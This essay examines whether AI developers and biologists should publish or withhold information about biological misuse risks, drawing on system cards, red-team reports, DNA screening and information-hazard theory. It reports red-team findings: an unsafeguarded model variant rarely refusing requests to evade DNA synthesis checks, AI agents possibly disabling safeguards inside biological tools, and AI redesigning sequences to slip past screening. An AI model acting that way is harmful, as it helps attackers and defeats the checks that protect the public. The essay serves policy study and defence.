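# Transparency and secrecy as ways to limit the misuse of AI in the life sciences

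## What can be disclosed about AI in biology, and to whom

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to survey the literature, plan experiments and design new proteins. Some of the same abilities could help someone spread disease deliberately, so companies that build the most capable systems test for this before release. When a test suggests that a system could give such help, the company can publish the result, tell only the government, or say nothing.

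Publishing the finding lets outside scientists check it and health authorities prepare, but it also advertises the system to anyone looking for that kind of help. A private report to government avoids this, but most of the people competent to check the finding can't do so. Silence keeps the finding from attackers but also spares the company some embarrassment, so outsiders have trouble telling why the company chose it.

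Companies often combine these approaches. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI announced that it would treat the system as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a rating that brings extra safeguards, and conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice. It disclosed the rating and how weak the grounds for it were, but not all of its questions to the system or all of the answers.

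Such tests try to measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that recites a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows one way to quantify uplift. (A system card, or model report, is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.) Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, which stands for help that saves an expert meaningful time. These ratings are opinions, and uplift trials can test them by comparing people working with and without AI.

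The other common term in the debate is information hazard, meaning true information whose spread may cause harm or help someone cause it. How hazardous a fact is depends a good deal on the reader, because a specialist may already know it and a layperson may be unable to use it.

### What there is to disclose

The information around an AI system comes in several kinds, which differ in what a reader can do with them.

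| What a developer or researcher can disclose | What outsiders gain | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods and code | The means to repeat and extend the work | A procedure or program to adapt |
| Training data | A view of what the model learned from | Material for training another model |
| Model weights | Freedom to run, study and modify the model | The same freedom, without the developer's safeguards |
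| Capability test results | Warning of what the model can do | A sign of which model is worth trying |
| Safeguard details | Grounds for judging whether the protections work | A description of what to get around |
| Misuse incidents | Evidence of who is attempting what | Hints about what the developer notices |

Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the hardest of these to take back. Anyone who obtains them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall these copies or see how people use them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, and Anthropic treats security against weight theft as one of its protections against biological misuse.

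Developers can disclose test results in more or less detail. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but it left the designs out of the report. It also said that it doubts whether the test predicts success in a real laboratory and plans to drop it, which is as useful for outsiders to know as the score.

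Developers also withhold test questions, often to keep scores meaningful rather than to stop attackers. If the questions were in a model's training data, it could answer them from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an unpublished set of 60 questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights a newer test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared. Even firm supporters of openness might accept secrecy for this purpose.

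A developer can explain the general design of its safeguards while keeping the working details secret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for risky biology requests and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic names the fields that still trigger the classifiers, including virology and toxicology, but does not publish the rules it uses to train them.

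A week after that announcement, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models and which it released to the public in redacted form. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The disclosure came about four months after the gap ended, when an attacker could do little with the information. Had Anthropic disclosed it in January, it would have alerted attackers to a gap that was still open.

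Misuse incidents are harder for outsiders to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases from roughly the previous nine months in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved gain-of-function research, which enhances pathogens in the laboratory to understand them. Anthropic did not present the cases as a sign of imminent attack, and acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine. Readers could not inspect the conversations and had to rely on the company's account.

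### Who can receive it

The public includes every other audience, including attackers, so information that a developer wants to keep from attackers can be shared only with a smaller group.

One such group is vetted researchers, whose identity and institution someone has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of a single model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a section on "trust-based access" to GPT-Rosalind-6, the company's model for the life sciences. Such arrangements are called managed access. They mainly let vetted scientists use a tool, while knowledge of its weak points tends to go to other people.

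Developers can give independent evaluators, among others, access that they withhold from the public. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without biological safeguards that OpenAI has not released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading DNA checks in which one early variant, running without OpenAI's separate classifiers, rarely refused requests. Variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness lay in one layer of several. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The model was released to the public on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December, so the public learned of the weakness only after it had been fixed.

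Developers can also let evaluators read material withheld from the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked from a copy of an Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public version. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions. The review concerns a different danger, the automation of research, but the arrangement would carry over to biology.

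Governments are the remaining audience. Bettelheim and Owens report that AI companies in the United States consult federal officials about risks voluntarily, and that a growing number of people want compulsory review instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce, is a likely reviewer. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needs to know that the most powerful models undergo such review. That would mean disclosing the details to officials and telling the public that officials had reviewed them.

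With six kinds of information and four audiences, there are twenty-four decisions to make about disclosure, not counting timing. OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's rating, gave SecureBio a version without safeguards, and kept the weights to itself, so neither "transparent" nor "secretive" describes its approach well. A person can consistently want safeguard failures published and weights kept secret, or want weights released and the details of misuse cases shared only with the police. People who disagree about openness in this field may be arguing about different items or audiences, so it helps to ask which ones they have in mind.

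### Chatbots, agents and biological AI models

The risk also depends on the kind of system. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn mostly from text and answer in ordinary language. An agent is a model of this kind that can also plan, use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Biological AI models instead learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. The best known is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A layperson would probably not know what to enter into a biological model or how to interpret the output.

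*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes the risks of chatbots from those of biological AI models, and most later writing follows this distinction. Sandbrink argues that chatbots lower the barrier to causing harm by making existing knowledge easier to access and use. Biological AI models raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that the most capable actors could do, because they may make it possible to design agents more dangerous than those found in nature.

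A chatbot matters more to a novice than a design tool does. Past attempts at biological weapons often failed because the people involved lacked skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed even though it had a trained virologist in charge of its programme and access to written laboratory procedures. Sandbrink attributes part of that failure to missing tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written procedures leave out, and suggests that a good AI laboratory assistant could supply some of it. Sandbrink leaves open whether verbal advice can replace practice at the bench. For experts, a chatbot mostly saves time, and the larger worry is a design tool that offers something no expert could have worked out unaided.

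Much of this was forecast in 2023, when the design tools could produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. The tools have since advanced. Bettelheim and Owens note that in August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus.

Biology also differs from chemistry in the maximum harm AI could enable. Researchers have used a drug-discovery program to show that AI can propose new toxic chemicals, but chemicals do not spread from person to person. Sandbrink argues that this limits how much worse AI could make chemical weapons, while a transmissible disease has no such limit. A disclosure rule strict enough for chemistry might therefore be too loose for biology.

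AI agents have begun to make the distinction between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools less clear. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes how an agent can pick the right biological tool for a task, prepare its inputs and interpret its results. This might let a person without training get some use out of software made for specialists. The Forum adds that an agent may ignore or disable safeguards inside the tool, so the agent and the surrounding systems need safeguards as well.

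AI agents can also rebuild biological AI models from published papers. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6 Astra with its refusals removed to do this in six tasks. According to OpenAI, the rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for those rebuilt by its previous model on the same tasks. If agents can do the same with riskier models, withholding a model's weights while publishing its method gives less protection than before.

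### The stages of an attack, and where DNA screening stands

A biological attack involves several stages and can fail at any of them. An attacker must generally choose an agent and make a plan, obtain the agent, produce enough of it, prepare it for use, and release it. Anthropic describes such processes as prone to failure and demanding of both knowledge and skill, so it tests its models on long, multi-step tasks as well as single questions. A chatbot could in principle offer advice at every stage, while a biological AI model would help mostly with design, before anything physical exists.

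Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and turning a design on a computer into a physical sample often involves one of these companies. DNA synthesis screening is the set of checks they run on the customer and the requested sequence. It belongs to the stage of obtaining the agent, and the Frontier Model Forum counts it among the chokepoints that make misuse less likely to succeed. A major advantage of screening is that the check is the same whether the customer used a closed chatbot, an open-weight model or a library.

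Screening of DNA synthesis orders has gaps. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* explains that many companies screen voluntarily. An attacker can look for one that does not. Screening also cannot stop someone who obtains a biological agent without placing an order. AI can redesign a hazardous sequence so that standard screening software fails to recognise it, although only some of the redesigned proteins worked in laboratory tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software catches some of these redesigns and will need continual revision.

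Screening companies are neither governments nor researchers in the usual sense, but they need to know how a model might get around their software so that they can improve it. That information is about the most hazardous thing an evaluator could publish. Still, a disclosure scheme that omits these companies leaves screening weaker than it needs to be.

### How developers rate their models in late 2026

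As of December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI treat their leading models as able to give serious help to a novice. Neither company rates any model it has released above the higher threshold, which concerns experts.

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds similarly. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's High rating also concerns novices and known threats. Its Critical rating covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle without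 human intervention.

The lower ratings date from 2025. Anthropic first released models with biological classifiers in May of that year, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI then put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same class. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, states that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

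The situation is the same with the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models it covers, Astra and Sol, are rated High for biology and chemistry. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2, released eight days earlier, below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it.

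These ratings are precautionary and do not demonstrate capability. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's marker on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On the unpublished Gryphon questions, the expert baseline is 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound. Whether Astra passed that test therefore depended on how refusals were counted, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both figures.

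Whether a model falls below the upper threshold, CB-2, is less certain than the ratings suggest. Anthropic judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to develop new tests for CB-2 with third parties, expand its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

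In practice, the ratings have mostly affected what ordinary users can ask. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate students and doctors. In the company's tests, the August revision cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted, and Anthropic accepts that this leaves Fable unfit for professional biology and drug development. Scientists who need more must apply for verified access. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

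All of this concerns general-purpose models. Biological AI models come from a much more scattered set of developers, many of them academic groups that routinely publish their code and weights. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers often release such models without even basic safety assessments. Many of these models therefore have no rating to publish or withhold.

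## The case for openness

Academic groups publish their biological AI models partly because their field expects it. Feilim Mac Gabhann, of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, told a 2025 workshop that 98% of computational studies in scientific journals share their code (US National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). Journals allow exceptions for biosecurity, but Valda Vinson of *Science* conceded that they "don't really have a good general solution" for deciding when to allow them.

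Protein designers have publicly defended openness. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* describes a 2024 statement in which more than 100 senior scientists promised to work in the open and to restrict access to AI systems only when they have "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". A few months earlier, two of the signatories, the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church, had put it more bluntly in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), urging funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods".

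These scientists accept some limits, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Five arguments and a Cold War precedent support this position. The arguments rest on different premises, so someone might, for example, accept the one about defenders' tools and reject the one about relations between states.

### Security by accomplishment

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to strengthen its military, and some wanted tighter controls on what scientists could publish or tell foreigners. A National Academies panel studied the problem and reported in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that the leak of technology was serious but that very little of it came from universities and open publication. More had leaked through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. The panel found no documented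 case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss.

The panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. On this view, a country stays safe by doing better science than its rivals, which its scientists can do only if they can read, correct and build on each other's work. Controls aimed at Soviet readers would also have slowed American scientists. As its best example, the panel argued that the free sharing of information about transistors in the early 1950s had given the United States its lead in electronics and computing.

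The panel would have allowed restrictions on university research only where four conditions held together:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- No other country with weaker controls could supply the same information.

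When research met all four criteria but did not need to be classified, the panel favoured mild measures. For example, a funding agency might get 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

The National Academies panel worried most about practical know-how. It thought that people seldom passed this on in writing and mostly learned it by working alongside others, so published papers looked fairly safe. The AI laboratory assistant that Sandbrink imagines would weaken this reason for considering them safe.

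The panel also assumed that getting ahead makes a country safer. That was plausible against a rival superpower, but a small group with one dangerous pathogen can attack without being ahead in anything. In biology, the argument works only if the extra science produces vaccines, tests and treatments in time to limit the harm from an attack. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, argued at the 2025 workshop that withholding knowledge delays this protection. She said there were gaps in what scientists know about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had spread to cows, because it has been so hard to do research on it.

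Later work by the Academies has added exceptions for biology. After the anthrax letters of 2001, an Academies committee listed seven kinds of research that could lower the barriers to biological weapons, and the government set up a national advisory board as a result. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a 2025 Academies study of AI in the life sciences, favours an if-then approach. If a model could reliably design a new pathogen, for example, experts would review it before publication. Gronvall described the 1982 preference for openness as holding even for nuclear weapons, but the panel noted that a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, lets the government control information about those. The precedent therefore supports keeping science open except for a small restricted area, which is close to what Stuart suggests.

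### Outside checking

Developers tend to share their colleagues' assumptions and have reasons to hope that their work succeeds. Outsiders bring other skills and are often keen to prove the developers wrong, so they find mistakes that an internal team misses. To do so, they need to see the work and, if it is software, run it.

Biologists objected in May 2024 when *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. A letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, complained that scientists could use the model only through a website, which limited them to ten predictions a day. They could not try it on new drug-like molecules, although this ability was one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting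 it. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of the month, according to *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion piece in Undark by the computer scientist Bryce Johnson.

Advocates of open-weight models extend the argument to AI in general. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used one. Safety filters on closed models can also block legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues concede that some checks require more than the weights. For example, a researcher needs some information about the training data to find out whether a model had already seen its test questions.

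All of this depends on competent outsiders looking for flaws, and on their findings reaching someone who can fix the flaws before they reach someone who would exploit them. Even if both happen, a critic can ask why a developer should open its work to the whole public rather than show it to a few experts in confidence, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. Advocates of openness reply that experts chosen by the developer, as Dunbrack was, see only what the developer lets them see. Publication can also motivate developers to fix flaws. Schneier (2004) notes in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that software companies used to deny that bugs existed, and didn't bother to fix them, until outsiders routinely published them.

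Motives are disputed in biology too, because a company could cite biosecurity when it is really protecting a product. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the journal as saying that biosecurity is among the factors it considers when deciding about code. Johnson replied that DeepMind had cited the commercial interests of its drug-discovery spin-off, and never biosecurity, as its reason for limiting access. The biosecurity concern wasn't invented, though. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) notes that DeepMind had assessed the model's risks before release and reported blocking a small number of viral proteins on its server.

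Writing as members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of protein-design laboratories, Curtis and colleagues surveyed about 50 people in that community. Most did not believe the safety reasons given for limiting access to protein-design tools, but their opinions varied widely on whether such limits are sometimes justified. The sample was small and self-selected, so it can't show how common the distrust is.

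Johnson himself would have accepted a partial release. DeepMind had published the code for an earlier model, AlphaMissense, but withheld part of the trained model to prevent unsafe uses. Researchers could rebuild such a model, at some expense, and test it themselves.

### Defences that survive exposure

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that sender and receiver share, has to stay secret. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, an army that follows the rule can change the key and keep using the cipher.

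"Security by obscurity" is a pejorative name for relying on attackers not to know how a defence works. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas designs are hard to vary. A defender can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but nobody can calculate how much it would take to work out a design.

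Applied to biology, the argument is that attackers will eventually have the AI tools and understand the safeguards, so protections should work even then. Baker and Church propose such a protection for DNA synthesis. Every synthesis machine would check each new sequence before making it and record it in a log, encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Investigators could search the log only in exceptional circumstances. If a new biological threat emerged, they could trace its DNA to the source. Knowing how this system works would help an attacker little and might deter them.

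Kerckhoffs, however, was writing about ciphers, which are a defence, and much of the sensitive information in biology concerns the attack. If someone publishes a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, people can't change their bodies the way they can change a cipher key, so the principle gives no reason to publish that sort of information. Princeton CITP accepts that some secrets have no substitute. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, for example, so it has to hide the route. On this reading, the principle is advice to rely on secrets that are easy to replace.

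The legal scholar Peter Swire, as summarised by Princeton CITP, offers a rough test of when secrecy helps. Secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system to learn how it works, and more when probing is hard or impossible. By that test, a developer gains little from hiding how a chatbot's filter works, since users can try different questions, at least until the developer bans them. Hiding the results of difficult laboratory work might help much more.

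Schneier grants that secrecy can keep information from "dumb" terrorists. That concession matters more in biology than in software if AI helps novices most. But he argues that the same secrecy also prevents citizens from judging whether the protections work, so nobody presses for better ones.

### Tools for defenders

Far more people want to cure diseases than to spread them. Google's chief executive has said that more than 1.8 million people used earlier versions of AlphaFold. Curtis and colleagues argue that developing a new biological agent takes significant resources and a deliberate intention to harm, which leaves few plausible attackers. An open tool therefore reaches many more defenders than attackers, including defenders in poorer laboratories that rely on free software.

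People trying to cause harm and people trying to prevent it would often want the same tool. A model that predicts how well a virus binds to human cells might help someone make a worse virus, but it might also help researchers spot dangerous natural variants or design a treatment. A developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other. The amino acid sequence a user enters into a protein model also doesn't show what they intend, whereas a question to a chatbot might.

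The benefits of computational protein design include the proteins in SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea and the United Kingdom approved and that outperformed AstraZeneca's vaccine in clinical tests. DNA screening also needs protein design tools, because current screening software can miss AI-designed sequences. Better software might predict a protein's shape and function. Curtis and colleagues argue that if design tools are open, screening can improve alongside them. Rosetta Commons says researchers are also working on ways to identify unknown AI-designed proteins in physical samples.

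Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, think that the label "dual-use" distorts policy because it leads governments to concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the benefits. They want governments to pay for uses that the market neglects, such as finding new antibiotics. This is a case for investment more than for openness, since a government could fund such work on restricted models. But it makes the benefits lost through restriction easier to see.

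Having more defenders than attackers isn't enough, since one successful attacker could start an epidemic while thousands of defenders were still working on a response. Defenders also have to turn the tools into protection faster than attackers turn them into weapons. Advocates of openness expect this because attackers still have to do laboratory work. Stuart regards AI designs as hypotheses on a computer that become a worry only when someone physically makes them. Baker and Church think it highly unlikely that anyone could create a dangerous agent in one attempt, and repeated attempts would leave more orders in their proposed log. But defenders have to do laboratory work too, and a vaccine design protects nobody until it has been through trials and manufacture. The slowness of this work therefore supports openness only if it delays attackers more than defenders.

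### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Their framework, which they base on threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model.
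2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For biology, the first step would mean saying whether the attacker is a lone student or a state laboratory, and the third would include DNA synthesis screening. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on biological risk did not establish the existing level of risk or present evidence of an increase. The researchers added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

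The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and plausible defences were hard to find.

How risky a release looks depends on the baseline. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, each can look harmless while the total risk grows large. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this problem. Their second and third steps describe a world without open models, so earlier releases can't be used to justify later ones. Curtis and colleagues use a looser baseline of what people could achieve with similar effort using existing tools or methods, so each new open model makes the next one look safer.

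Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't weigh added risk against benefits, so it can't settle a release decision by itself. It also doesn't cover unforeseen dangers, which is a serious gap for open weights because a developer who discovers such a danger after release can't take the model back. The paper found that the evidence for added biological risk was weak, but that finding reflects the research available in February 2024, over a year before developers began adding safeguards because their models might seriously help novices.

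### Trust between states

Arms-control specialists want openness about which biological laboratories exist, what they do and why. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no formal verification system. A defensive programme may study the same pathogens as an offensive one, with the same equipment, so a government that can't see inside a rival's laboratories may assume the rival is developing weapons. If it responds with secret work of its own, the rival has reason to suspect the same.

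The nonprofit NTI works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Its paper *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* gives two recent examples of behaviour that NTI fears could lead to a biological arms race. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was backing the development of biological weapons in Ukraine, which both accused countries firmly deny. In 2024 satellite images revealed a major expansion of Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historic links to biological weapons.

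AI adds to governments' uncertainty about biological research. Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025), in *Strengthening Transparency at the AI-Biotech Nexus*, warn that companies and universities are using AI for powerful biological research outside government oversight. They suggest that Southeast Asian countries voluntarily share their policies and oversight rules for AI in biology. They also think AI could be used to check compliance, for example by analysing satellite images to help tell legitimate research from weapons work.

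Members of the convention already report on their own activities through what they call confidence-building measures, but many specialists consider these reports insufficient. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a full verification regime, but specialists disagree about whether one would be feasible in biology. NTI proposes "enhanced transparency", which would go further than the current reports but stop short of full verification. In August 2025 it offered governments a set of options, including a pilot project on site visits with standardised sampling and a structured process for assessing compliance.

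Openness can reduce suspicion only if the suspicion comes at least partly from ignorance and governments believe what they see. Some accusations are propaganda, which disclosure won't stop. A state with a weapons programme could also open its harmless laboratories and keep the others shut. NTI claims only that greater transparency would reduce misunderstandings and make a secret programme harder to conceal.

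This argument supports a different kind of disclosure from the other four. A government can show its neighbours who works in a laboratory, and for what purpose, without publishing the laboratory's methods or a model's weights. NTI can therefore press states to be more open while also calling for stronger guardrails on AI tools that design proteins.

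## The case for withholding

Most people who argue for withholding biological information want to withhold only a little of it. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, expect more openness in most biological research to improve defences against disease. They worry about the rest, such as work on building and altering viruses, where shared code, data or laboratory instructions might help someone start a pandemic. Physics has had a similar exception since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all information on nuclear weapons secret by default.

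Baker, Church and their allies put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. For the dangerous results that remain, advocates of withholding would put it on whoever wants to publish, because a scientist who wrongly withholds a result can still publish it later but can't take back one published by mistake.

### How true information does harm

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) lists six ways sharing true information can create a risk.

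| Hazard | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | A general idea, without the details | The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention | A pointer to something already known | A defence debate that dwells on viruses rather than explosives |
| Template | An example that others imitate | A bad role model |
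| Signalling | What a message reveals about its sender | Serious academics avoiding a topic because it attracts cranks |
| Evocation | The way someone presents the information | A vivid description that stirs feelings a dry one would not |

A precaution against one type of information hazard may do nothing about another. If a journal removes a genetic sequence from a paper, it deals with the data hazard, but readers still learn that the experiment worked. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can itself encourage someone to repeat it.

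Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the costs. He does not conclude that secrecy is the right policy, and he suggests that the strongest argument for complete openness may itself rest on an information hazard, namely that making convenient exceptions could weaken the habit of telling the truth.

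*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies these ideas to biology and argues that the danger of a fact depends on who might use it. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, scientists can share an easily discovered fact widely, because those attackers probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might not discover the same fact on their own. AI developers' lower thresholds concern novices, and publishing even fairly obvious things could help them. Gigi Gronvall, one of the paper's co-authors, later argued that withholding knowledge delays protection, so the camps for and against withholding overlap.

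### What one mistake could cost

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, has made the most forceful case for withholding. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argues that COVID-19 showed that even a relatively mild pandemic virus can kill more people than any nuclear device. A virus can also spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines. It may not help much that most attackers fail if even one succeeds.

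Esvelt wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that could credibly be expected to start a new pandemic. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to make a virus from its published genome, but they did not know which one to make. He therefore wants scientists to stop doing the small group of experiments that would identify such a virus, and wants a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, to forbid them worldwide.

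The treaty would only need to restrain well-meaning scientists, not every rogue state. Results of this kind are easy to fake, so Esvelt expects people to doubt them unless a reputable laboratory confirms them. He also thought that computer models could not yet identify such viruses and would be hard to train to do so without data from these experiments. If so, withholding the data would also limit AI models, though biological models have improved a good deal since 2022.

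Researchers usually identify dangerous viruses to stop them from spreading naturally from animals to people. Esvelt estimates that publishing the identifications would kill a hundred people for every person it might save. He reasons that pandemic-capable viruses in nature are thought to outnumber the severe natural pandemics in a century by more than a hundred to one, so any one virus has less than a 1% chance of causing such a pandemic in that time. He assumes a 1% chance each year that someone will deliberately release an identified virus, or about one expected release per century. Even if publishing the identification always prevented the natural pandemic, it would cause about a hundred times as many pandemics as it prevented.

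The least certain number is the 1% yearly risk. Esvelt calls it conservative and supports it with a few historical examples, including Seiichi Endo, the virologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. Endo failed, but Esvelt thinks a modern Endo would do better because the methods have become easier. Someone who thinks practical know-how is still a serious barrier would choose a much lower number. But on Esvelt's other assumptions, publication causes more pandemics than it prevents unless the yearly risk is below about one in 10,000.

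Esvelt wants only some discoveries kept secret. He invented a form of gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered trait through a wild species, and told nobody until he was confident that it favoured defence. It spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. If a countermeasure to a threat looks feasible but doesn't exist, he wants the discoverer to develop it privately before revealing the threat. He wants discoverers to stay silent if no countermeasure is in sight, and to look for a safer way to get the same benefits.

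In 2001 an Australian team trying to control mouse numbers reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. This raised fears that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in a similar way. Some experts thought the paper did a service by prompting work on drugs for smallpox. Lewis and colleagues reply that because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, the case for raising the alarm has to meet a higher standard than for a toxin that does not spread. They add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it would do more damage than overestimating it.

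### Warnings that help attackers

An attacker has many ways to do harm and has to work out which are worth pursuing. Bostrom argues that defenders can unintentionally do this work for the attacker by identifying and discussing their own worst vulnerabilities, and that the better they do this, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker. He calls this an attention hazard, and it can arise even when every fact in the discussion is already public.

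Lewis and colleagues give Japan as a historical example. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers considered such weapons useful. It developed its own and used them in the Second World War. Lewis and colleagues add that American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme.

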